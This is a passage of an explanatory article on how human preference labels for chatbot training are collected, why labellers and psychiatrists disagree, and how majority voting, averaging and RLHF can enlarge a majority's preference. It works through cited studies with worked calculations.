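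Occhipinti and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which a person's past labels or stated values predicted their judgements better than demographics did. A developer who wants a range of views may therefore learn more from a short labelling trial than from a demographic questionnaire. Developers already run such trials, but they have used them to find applicants who agree with the researchers, as with InstructGPT.

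Demographic differences can still matter in training, even when they barely help predict one person's label. Training combines thousands of judgements, so individual quirks tend to cancel out while shared tendencies add up. Suppose men and women each supply 2,500 ratings, and 50% of the women's ratings call an answer toxic compared with 45% of the men's. Knowing a participant's gender would barely help predict a single rating, but the men's data would contain 125 fewer toxic labels. Hard training against the reward model can then magnify this small difference, as it did the 3–2 split in the running example.

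Instead of recruiting varied labellers, a developer could tell an AI judge to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree, but this works worst for minority groups, which ordinary recruitment already tends to miss. Occhipinti and colleagues compared each judge's ratings with those of real people who fitted the description. Averaged over all groups, the instruction seemed to make little difference to judges trained to follow instructions, but it moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest when the judges rated offensiveness, and it was worse when the description combined two characteristics.

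### Labellers can choose only from the answers they see

Even a perfectly representative group of labellers has to choose among the answers it is given. Developers usually produce these answers by sampling several replies from one model or a few. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, examined whether such answers cover the range that people want.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. One answer was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three so that two favoured opposing values and one balanced them.

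Most of the prompts covered two scales of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, including religious belief, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. In every country, people's choices varied widely around the middle of these scales.

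The models' answers varied much less. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts and used an AI judge to place the answers on the two scales. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of the people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model on each.

This percentage includes people whose preferences were more secular or individualistic than any model's answers, and in that respect it favours the models. But the main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the ordinary Llama reply, so it can't show how many would have been content with one. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

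The lean affects which answers labellers see. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt from the same model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, averaged across models, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, didn't reliably help, because a model can express the same values in different words.

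The researchers then told a single model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". The instruction did not mention tradition or survival, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%. The model could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

One of the study's examples is a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some labellers might want an answer that draws on religious faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 40% would choose a religious answer if they saw one, and 15% of sets contain one:

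- With these labellers and these sets, at most 6% of comparisons can record a preference for a religious answer.
- If the developer recruits only people who would choose a religious answer, the figure rises to 15%.
- If the developer keeps the original labellers but includes a religious answer in 60% of sets, it rises to 24%.

In the sets without a religious answer, people who wanted one still have to choose. They may choose by length or warmth, and the data will show only that they preferred one secular answer to another. A reward model trained on these comparisons cannot learn from them that these people would have preferred a religious answer.

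### Would answers from several models solve the problem?

Sampling from several companies' models adds less variety than one might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 replies formed two clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

The team also gave the models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while answers to the same request from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. Some similarity is inevitable because answers to the same request share a subject. But the team also found identical phrases in answers from different companies' models, including in descriptions of an imaginary range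 of phone cases.

Models also tend to give the same advice on questions that divide people. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,200 everyday dilemmas to 25 models and had ten people judge each dilemma. A typical dilemma was whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit this to an anxious team. When people split evenly between the two possible actions, a model recommended the same action in more than 91% of its repeated answers, on average. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, more than 83% of those answers still agreed.

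By rough arithmetic, a labeller comparing two answers would see the same advice in both about 80% of the time if they came from the same model, and about 70% of the time if they came from two different models. These figures may overstate how similar ordinary replies are, because the researchers told the models to commit to one action, whereas ordinary replies can set out both options. But replies that set out both options don't let labellers show which advice they prefer either.

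### What do similar answers do to training?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also ran a training test with three datasets that shared the opening prompts from PRISM's conversations and differed only in their candidate answers. The first used answers sampled separately from Llama 3.3, the second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used answers that Llama 3.3 generated together under an instruction to make them diverse.

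An AI judge based on GPT-4o took the place of the labellers. It chose whichever answer better fitted a target value, which was traditional, secular-rational, survival or self-expression, depending on the run. The researchers then tried to teach two Llama models the target value by four methods:

- Prompting, in which the model sees ten example prompts with their preferred answers and its parameters stay the same.
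- Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers.
- DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Finally, the judge compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. If training had no effect, the adapted model would win about 50% of the time. The three methods that change parameters produced win rates close to 50% with the separately sampled answers, even when those answers came from 21 models, and between about 70% and 90% with the diverse answers. Prompting also worked better with the diverse answers.

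The improvement extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. This is probably because choosing a secular answer over a religious one gives a model a much clearer signal of what the chooser wants than choosing the slightly more secular of two secular answers.

On 120 comparisons that people had labelled by hand, the AI judge matched their labels 86% of the time for traditional and secular values and 78% of the time for survival and self-expression. Its errors probably don't explain why training worked on one dataset and failed on the other two, because it judged all three. But the test is weaker because the same judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results. People might have seen less change in the models than the judge's scores showed.

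These conditions gave the choice of labeller a very good chance of affecting the chatbot, because the simulated labeller applied a single value to every comparison, whereas real people would have brought many competing preferences. Even so, the labeller could barely change the chatbot when the candidate answers were alike. A developer who recruits more varied labellers but keeps sampling candidate answers in the usual way may therefore see little change in the model, and could wrongly conclude that the labellers' values don't matter.

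The test also suggests why Ali and colleagues detected differences between groups. Their uncensored model had written answers under five conditions: with no special instruction, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, and with a focus on promoting equality. Participants were therefore reacting to real differences in values. The gap between liberal-trained and conservative-trained models would probably have been smaller than 0.049 if participants had rated ordinary replies from one commercial chatbot.

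Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the diversity instruction to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, labellers chose among four answers: three that a model had written to differ in values and one ordinary Llama reply. At least ten people labelled the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices among the same answers, which PRISM doesn't allow.

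Asking for diverse values won't produce every answer a labeller might want. Four replies to the medication message could range from religious to secular and still not include a question about how the user has been sleeping. A labeller who has lived through a manic episode might think that question matters most, but could add it to the data only by writing their own answer.

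## Why do labellers disagree, and do experts disagree less?

Labellers who see the same answers often choose different ones, and how a developer should respond depends on why. If someone clicked the wrong button, the developer can throw out the label. If labellers read an unclear request in different ways, it may be best for the chatbot to ask the user what they meant. But if labellers want different things from a chatbot, cleaning the data won't help, and somebody has to decide which preferences it should follow.

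### What ordinary labellers disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a higher score as a preference.

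A pair of answers counted as diverging if labellers favoured different answers and at least one labeller had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this definition. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some labellers strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

To find out why, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

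| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the chatbot is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
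| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Some disagreements arose because the request was unclear. For example, one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer described the chatbot as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt ready for instructions. Labellers also disagreed over length, as when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift and got 356 words from one model and 53 from another. Other disagreements involved refusals. When a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, only one of the two answers engaged with the request. Labellers also disagreed when an answer contained an error, such as one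 that responded to a number theory question by recommending a method that finds prime numbers but doesn't solve the problem.

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than labellers' mistakes.

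The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, without asking the labellers why they chose as they did. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a difference in length may not have caused the disagreement. The "errors" class also covers flaws in the answers. No category covers labellers who misread the question or stopped paying attention, so the researchers could not have found much carelessness.

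A high rate of splits is weak evidence that labellers' tastes differ, because carelessness alone could produce one. If four labellers hold the same view of every pair but each records the wrong choice 10% of the time, they will split on about 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), not far below MultiPref's 39%.

The kappas are better evidence of how much disagreement comes from carelessness. If each answer is equally likely to win, two labellers who each slip on 10% of pairs would still have a kappa of about 0.64. They would have to slip on about a quarter of pairs to bring it down to MultiPref's 0.268. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding that people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A slip rate of 15% would produce that much inconsistency, and a kappa of about 0.5 between two people. If people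 are similarly inconsistent when they compare chatbot answers, carelessness explains a good part of the disagreement in MultiPref, but probably not all of it.

What labellers disagree about also depends on the conversations they see, as the table shows. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, which probably explains why its labellers often disagreed about safety and about how to refuse. Neither cause appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. A developer could conclude from data like HelpSteer2 that people mostly disagree about length and formatting, and learn nothing about how they would split over the medication message.

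Training can easily erase this kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favour one answer about as strongly when people disagree over a pair of answers as when they agree.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues tested whether trained clinicians agree more, at least about what is dangerous, with three US-trained psychiatrists who had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience.

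The researchers wrote prompts about problems ranging from hopelessness to hallucinations, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. In the most open version of one prompt, the user says they are drinking far more than before and failing at work. In the least open version, the user says only that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate" and that mornings are bad. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

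After a 90-minute training session, each of the three psychiatrists rated all 360 answers on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was below 0.30 on all eight qualities. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Quality | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Lowest and highest average among the psychiatrists |
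|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 2.13 and 3.82 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 3.96 and 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 3.94 and 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 3.78 and 4.28 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 2.94 and 4.19 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 3.69 and 4.42 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 3.51 and 4.20 |
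| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.54 and 3.94 |

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described quite different approaches. One always began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone. Answers that avoided harm generally passed, and this psychiatrist gave the highest ratings, with an average of 4.19. Another, whose ratings averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and objected to answers that were safe but so cold that the person would close the chat. The strictest, with an average of 3.64, emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

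The widest gap was over boundaries, meaning how clearly a chatbot explains its limits and when it advises professional help. The strictest psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Few did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. That psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the strictest one gave 163 of those a 2. Their average scores differed by 1.69 points on a scale of 1 to 5.

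### What a negative alpha means

An alpha of −0.203 for boundaries means the psychiatrists' ratings of the same answer differed more than ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would have. This can happen even when no two psychiatrists disagree about which answers are better.

Suppose one person rates ten answers 4 each and another rates the same answers 2 each. Their ratings of each answer differ by two points, so the average squared difference is 4. If you draw two of the 20 ratings at random, they will differ 10 times in 19 on average, so the expected squared difference is 4 × 10/19, or about 2.1. Alpha is 1 − 4/2.1, or about −0.9. This makes their agreement look much worse than chance, even though they differ only in how strict they are.

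The boundaries scores showed a similar pattern. Jafari and colleagues write that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. This fairly describes the level of the scores, but it doesn't mean the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, which suggests a very weak tendency to rank the answers in the same order.

A psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 teaches a reward model almost nothing about which answer is better.

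### Do experts disagree most when the stakes are highest?

Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, though by their own measure it was marginally higher on hallucinations. They measured disagreement by how far the ratings of an answer lay from their average. This was 0.602 points for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest of the ten categories.

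The psychiatrists disagreed more about the most dangerous subjects, but only by about 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale, and each category contained just 36 answers. The statistical test also compared a category near the top with the one at the bottom. If you pick the extremes out of ten categories, you are likely to find a gap even when the true differences are small.

There is still good reason to expect experts to disagree when they label answers about suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies which found that clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Psychiatrists who can't reliably tell which patients are at risk will also struggle to judge which chatbot answers are dangerous.

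### Would more psychiatrists help?

Jafari and colleagues argue that larger groups of labellers can't resolve this kind of disagreement, and that better measurement can't either. On the number of labellers, their own figures point to a more complicated answer. The ICC for all eight qualities together was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist but 0.525 for the average of the three. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is

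reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With ten psychiatrists, the formula gives 0.79. Boundaries would need about 40 psychiatrists to reach the same figure. The formula assumes that the added psychiatrists would resemble a random sample of the profession, and three people are too few to establish that, but it shows that a larger group should produce a steadier average.

The researchers are right that a steady average doesn't settle whether a chatbot ought to say that it is an AI. If half of all psychiatrists think it must and half think it needn't, asking 1,000 of them will measure the disagreement very precisely but won't resolve it.

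A study with more psychiatrists would also show whether the three approaches are common. This one had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so nobody can separate the effect of a safety-first philosophy, for example, from the habits of the psychiatrist who held it. The psychiatrists also explained their approaches after they had finished rating, and people can describe their past decisions as more systematic than they were.

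The strictest psychiatrist gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each psychiatrist applied a single coherent philosophy. Jafari and colleagues take these scores to mean that this psychiatrist saw the most danger in the answers, in keeping with the low marks for boundaries and empathy. But on the rating scale they print, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed that scale, the strictest one saw the least danger.

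### Would better questions help?

Some of the disagreement seems to come from how the questions were worded. On the boundaries scale, a 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits none of the five levels, so each psychiatrist had to decide which half of the description counted. The three could easily have been asked separately whether the answer said it came from an AI, and they would surely have agreed on that. They might still have disagreed about whether it should say so, but the data would then have shown what they disagreed about.

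The psychiatrists also hardly distinguished between severity and likelihood of harm, as their ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.914. One psychiatrist's ratings for empathy and boundaries were closely correlated (0.901), while another's were almost unrelated (0.051).

The ICC may exaggerate how much the psychiatrists disagreed, because it depends on how much the answers differ in quality. All four models were fairly capable, and every psychiatrist's average rating for both kinds of harm was close to or above 4. When most answers are about equally safe, small differences between raters outweigh the differences between answers. The same three psychiatrists might have had a much higher ICC if some of the answers had been very bad.

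The raters also knew very little about the users, since every prompt was a single invented message. One psychiatrist pointed out that each rater might be imagining a different person. Researchers can partly fix this by supplying the missing details.

A much larger dataset, from HealthBench, gives some idea of how far narrower questions and fuller information might reduce disagreement. HealthBench tests chatbots' answers to health questions, and doctors judged whether an answer met a specific criterion, yes or no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 doctors. Two doctors usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because doctors said yes 77% of the time, two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. By rough calculation, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance,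 was therefore a little under 0.4.

With these narrower questions, consistent differences in strictness between physicians almost disappeared, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation. Judging a question in their own specialty made no detectable difference, although the researchers call this a weak test because they had to guess specialties from the kinds of cases each physician handled. Emergency referrals, the most obviously high-stakes group of cases, had a disagreement rate of 25.8%, towards the upper end of a narrow range of 19% to 30%.

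Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to the individual case, and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely built into the task. But their calculation had no separate term for the quality of each answer, so the 81.8% includes real differences between answers that met a criterion and answers that didn't, not just disagreement.

A separate group of physicians had marked which prompts lacked context or had ambiguous wording, and which were uncertain because medicine has no settled answer. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. For example, if physicians disagreed on 20% of prompts without these problems, they would disagree on 39% of prompts with them. Real medical uncertainty had no effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit it.

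This partly supports giving labellers more information, but the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody rewrote the unclear prompts to see whether physicians would then agree.

Narrow questions can also lead labellers to agree on classifications that few other people would accept. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked so hard to make labellers agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show full of fights.

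### So do experts disagree less?

None of these studies had experts and ordinary labellers judge the same answers on the same scale, so they can't settle whether experts disagree less. The psychiatrists' overall ICC of 0.269 is almost identical to MultiPref's weighted kappa of 0.268, and the two statistics measure agreement in similar ways. But the psychiatrists had harder material and rated answers one at a time instead of comparing them. The figures therefore don't show that experts disagree as much as other labellers, but they are a reason not to assume that hiring experts will produce agreement.

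Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Field trials for the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, tested whether clinicians who saw the same patient reached the same diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues report kappas from 0.20 to 0.78, while Borgohain and Mariathas report that some of the 23 diagnoses fell below 0.20. Major depression, one of the most familiar diagnoses, had a kappa of 0.28.

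The psychiatrists who rated chatbots therefore agreed about as well as clinicians diagnosing depression, and much less well than clinicians making the most reliable diagnoses. Their disagreement looks more like an old problem in psychiatry than one specific to chatbots. The comparison also suggests that experts' agreement depends heavily on what they are judging, so a developer can't learn from one study how well its own experts will agree.

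### The form of the task changes the labels

Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists scored answers one at a time. Comparisons ought to produce more agreement, because a labeller's general strictness no longer matters.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 people on a graduate computer science course. The study used 720 conversations from Anthropic's data, each with two possible replies. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two replies. Two people judged each item, and the same people did both tasks.

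Comparisons did not improve agreement. The weighted kappa was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. People were also inconsistent across the two tasks. The researchers used each person's single ratings to work out which reply that person should have preferred, and this matched the person's actual choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as an option. Two different people making the same comparison agreed almost as often, 59% of the time.

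That comparison slightly understates agreement, because many of the mismatches involved "no preference" rather than a reversal. When the researchers counted "no preference" as compatible with either choice, people agreed with themselves 88% of the time and with others 81%.

People also disagreed about different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two people's scores differed by at least three points, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. A developer that removes contested items from its data may therefore remove different ones depending on how it asked the question.

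Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons measure somewhat different things. They may be right, but nobody did the same task twice, so the experiment can't rule out that people were simply inconsistent. Some people might have changed just as many answers if they had repeated the comparisons. Xu and Jurgens list several other features of a task that can shift labels, including unclear guidelines, finer rating scales, the order of items and fatigue.

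### How to tell error, ambiguity and differences of values apart

A developer with a 3–2 split over the medication message can learn a lot by going back to the same five people.

The simplest check is to show labellers the same item again after a few weeks, in the same format and without their earlier answers. If some of them switch, the disagreement was partly due to carelessness, or they found the two answers about equally good and had no way to say so. If they make the same choices, carelessness is unlikely to be the explanation, but they may still be wrong. Someone who mistakenly believes that it is always safe to stop psychiatric medication suddenly will probably make the same mistake a month later. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't make this check, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once.

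The causes of disagreement are easier to identify when the same people label many items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out a statistical method for separating the effects of item difficulty, individual labellers' stable habits, and the tendency of particular pairs of labellers to agree. In its case study, labellers' habits and the tendency of certain pairs to agree explained more of the disagreement than item difficulty did.

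The developer can also fill in what the message leaves out. In one version, the user adds that they haven't slept for three nights and have never felt better. In another, they say they came off the medication over six months with their psychiatrist's help. If all five labellers choose the cautious answer for the first version and the warm one for the second, they originally disagreed because they had made different guesses about the user, not because they had different values. Real users will still send the short version, so the developer should probably have labellers consider an answer that asks for the missing details.

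If the split survives both checks, the labellers' reasons become important. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows how to collect and use them, though its task was unrelated to chatbots. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier labellers had disagreed. For each pair, they decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they saw everybody's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense.

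Labellers rejected only about 11% of their own reasons, but these rejections exposed a mistaken label in 37.6% of the items. Removing the labels they no longer stood by raised agreement, measured by alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. By the labellers' own account, much of what had looked like legitimate disagreement was therefore error, though most of the gap between 0.35 and perfect agreement remained. The method may overstate the errors, because a person who reads three colleagues' reasons can give in to them without having made a mistake.

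*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), another study of how people judge whether one sentence follows from another, found that people who used the same kind of reasoning were very likely to choose the same label. This is partly why, when labellers disagree, their reasons can show where their thinking differed.

Two labellers might both prefer the warm answer to the medication message, but for different reasons. One thinks people rarely relapse after stopping medication, and the other thinks a chatbot shouldn't question how someone says they feel. The developer can check the first belief against medical evidence and correct the labeller if necessary, but evidence can't settle the second. If another labeller believes just as firmly that a chatbot should always raise the possibility of relapse, relabelling the item won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide which view the chatbot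 should follow.

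## What happens when disagreement is settled by vote or average?

A preference dataset can contain tens of thousands of comparisons, so developers rarely decide contested items one at a time. They usually pick a formula and apply it to the whole dataset. In the running example, the choice of formula determines whether the two votes for the cautious answer reach the reward model at all, and training can then greatly enlarge the difference this makes.

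### Six ways to record a 3–2 split

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the theory of voting to AI. It distinguishes hard labels, which record one verdict per item, from soft labels, which record how opinion was distributed. Hard labels are more common. The table shows what six methods do with the medication message, for which three labellers prefer the warm answer (A) and two prefer the cautious one (B).

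| Method | Record that reaches training | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A is better | Both votes for B, and how close the vote was |
| Average rating | A, B or a tie, depending on how strongly people felt | Whether people were divided or indifferent |
| Dropping disputed items | Nothing | The whole item |
| Weighting labellers by estimated reliability | One winner, with a probability of being right | Any view that the method treats as an error |
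| Keeping every label | 60% for A | Who chose which answer, and how much they cared |
| Modelling labellers separately | A predicted vote for each labeller, or a range of scores | Little, but somebody must still combine the predictions |

Averaging can overturn a vote. In the earlier example, the five labellers' scores were −2, −2, −1, +2 and +2, with negative numbers favouring A. A wins the vote three to two, but the average is −0.2, which rounds to a tie. If the three who like A only slightly prefer it and the two who like B feel strongly, the scores might be −1, −1, −1, +3 and +3. These average +0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for B. Averaging also hides disagreement, because a tie between labellers with strong opposing preferences looks the same as a tie among labellers with no preference.

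If the item is dropped, the reward model will still have to score warm and cautious replies to messages like this one, using whatever it learned from less disputed items.

The best-known version of reliability weighting, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at the true label of every item, often the majority's choice. It estimates each labeller's error rates against those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the results settle. As Xu and Jurgens explain, these methods assume that every item has a single hidden true label and that disagreement is noise.

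In a simplified version, a labeller who is right a fraction *a* of the time gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). Suppose the three who chose A are right 60% of the time and the two who chose B are right 80% of the time. Each vote for A then counts for 0.41 and each vote for B for 1.39, so B wins by 2.77 to 1.22. If A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, B now has an 83% chance of being right. A developer would want this result if the two who chose B were careful and the other three were not.

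The method usually has no independent evidence of who is right, so it relies on how often people agree. As a result, it can rate a minority as less accurate simply because their values differ. In the earlier screening example, the warm and cautious groups disagree on 40% of items and apply their own standards correctly 90% of the time. If the warm group is larger and the first guesses follow its standard, warm labellers will appear to be right 90% of the time and cautious ones only 58%. A warm vote then counts nearly seven times as much as a cautious one, and the 3–2 split becomes a 99.7% probability that A is the true answer.

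Keeping every label avoids this, because the reward model learns the 60–40 split as it stands.

Other methods model the labellers themselves. Jury learning, which Xu and Jurgens describe, uses the text and each labeller's past labels and demographics to predict how that labeller would vote. The developer can then choose a jury, perhaps half psychiatrists and half people who have lived through psychosis, and use its predicted verdict. A distributional reward model instead gives each answer a range of scores, with a wider range for more contested answers.

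With either approach, the developer still has to choose the jury or decide how much a wide range should count against an answer. Jury learning also requires knowing which labeller gave which label, and public datasets often omit this. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how the choice of labellers affects model rankings, had to drop HelpSteer2 for this reason.

### How training enlarges a majority

Even a reward model that records the split perfectly doesn't produce a chatbot that reproduces it. Suppose the training data contain many messages like the one about medication, and a share p of labellers prefer A. If the developer keeps every label, the reward model fits the data best when it predicts exactly that share, which means a score gap of

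g = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Reinforcement learning then multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(g/β), where β sets the price of drifting from the starting model. If the two answers begin equally likely, substituting for g gives final odds of

( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, which turned the 60% majority in the earlier example into odds of about 58 to 1.

Aggregation can enlarge the majority before training begins. Suppose the developer asks three new people about each message and records only the majority's verdict. If each person has a 60% chance of preferring A, at least two of them will prefer it 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). All three will choose A on 21.6% of messages and B on 6.4%, so if the developer instead keeps only the messages on which all three agree, A wins about 77% of them.

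| Labels used | Share of training labels favouring A | Chatbot gives A, β = 1 | Chatbot gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label | 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 64.8% | 99.8% |
| Unanimous items only | 77.1% | 77.1% | 99.9995% |

Training causes most of the enlargement, but the choice of labels still greatly affects how often the chatbot gives the minority's answer. With β at 0.1, it gives answer B about once in 59 replies if the developer keeps every label, once in 448 if the developer settles disagreements by majority vote, and about once in 190,000 if the developer keeps only unanimous items.

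The derivation agrees with a result that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They show that, for two answers, the best policy under RLHF or DPO gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer it. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's gives the formula above. In their example, an answer that 80% of people prefer gets a probability of 99.9999% when β is 0.1. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so an exponent of 10 is at the low end of the usual range.

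Training on the majority's preference makes the favoured answer the usual one only if the starting model already gives it often enough. If the starting model gave the warm answer only 1% of the time, the same training with every label kept would raise this to about 37%, and the cautious answer would still be more common.

The exact percentages are not forecasts, because real training stops short of the optimum and the formula treats the reward model as perfectly accurate about one isolated choice. But they illustrate why keeping every label may not be enough. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that a method meant to preserve diversity can take account of varied preferences and still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

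### Votes ignore how much people care

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from the warm answer and 40% lose 10 units, perhaps because they are the ones heading for a manic episode. The cautious answer gives everyone 0. The warm answer wins the vote, yet its average benefit is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

If the 40% instead lose only 1 unit each, the average benefit of the warm answer becomes +0.2, which makes it the better answer by this standard. But if everyone votes for what benefits them, the votes are 60% for A and 40% for B in both cases, so no formula based only on the votes can distinguish the two cases, however many votes there are.

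Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover which answer has the higher average benefit. They trace the problem to hidden context, their term for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the labeller is, the instructions they followed and any lapse of attention.

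Their invented example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for poorer students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the majority's experience but could leave poorer students without money they need.

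Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons do recover the right order if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and meet some mild mathematical conditions. That might be roughly true of two recipes for lentil soup. It is not true of the medication message, where the warm answer would affect people very differently and the cautious one would affect them all in much the same way.

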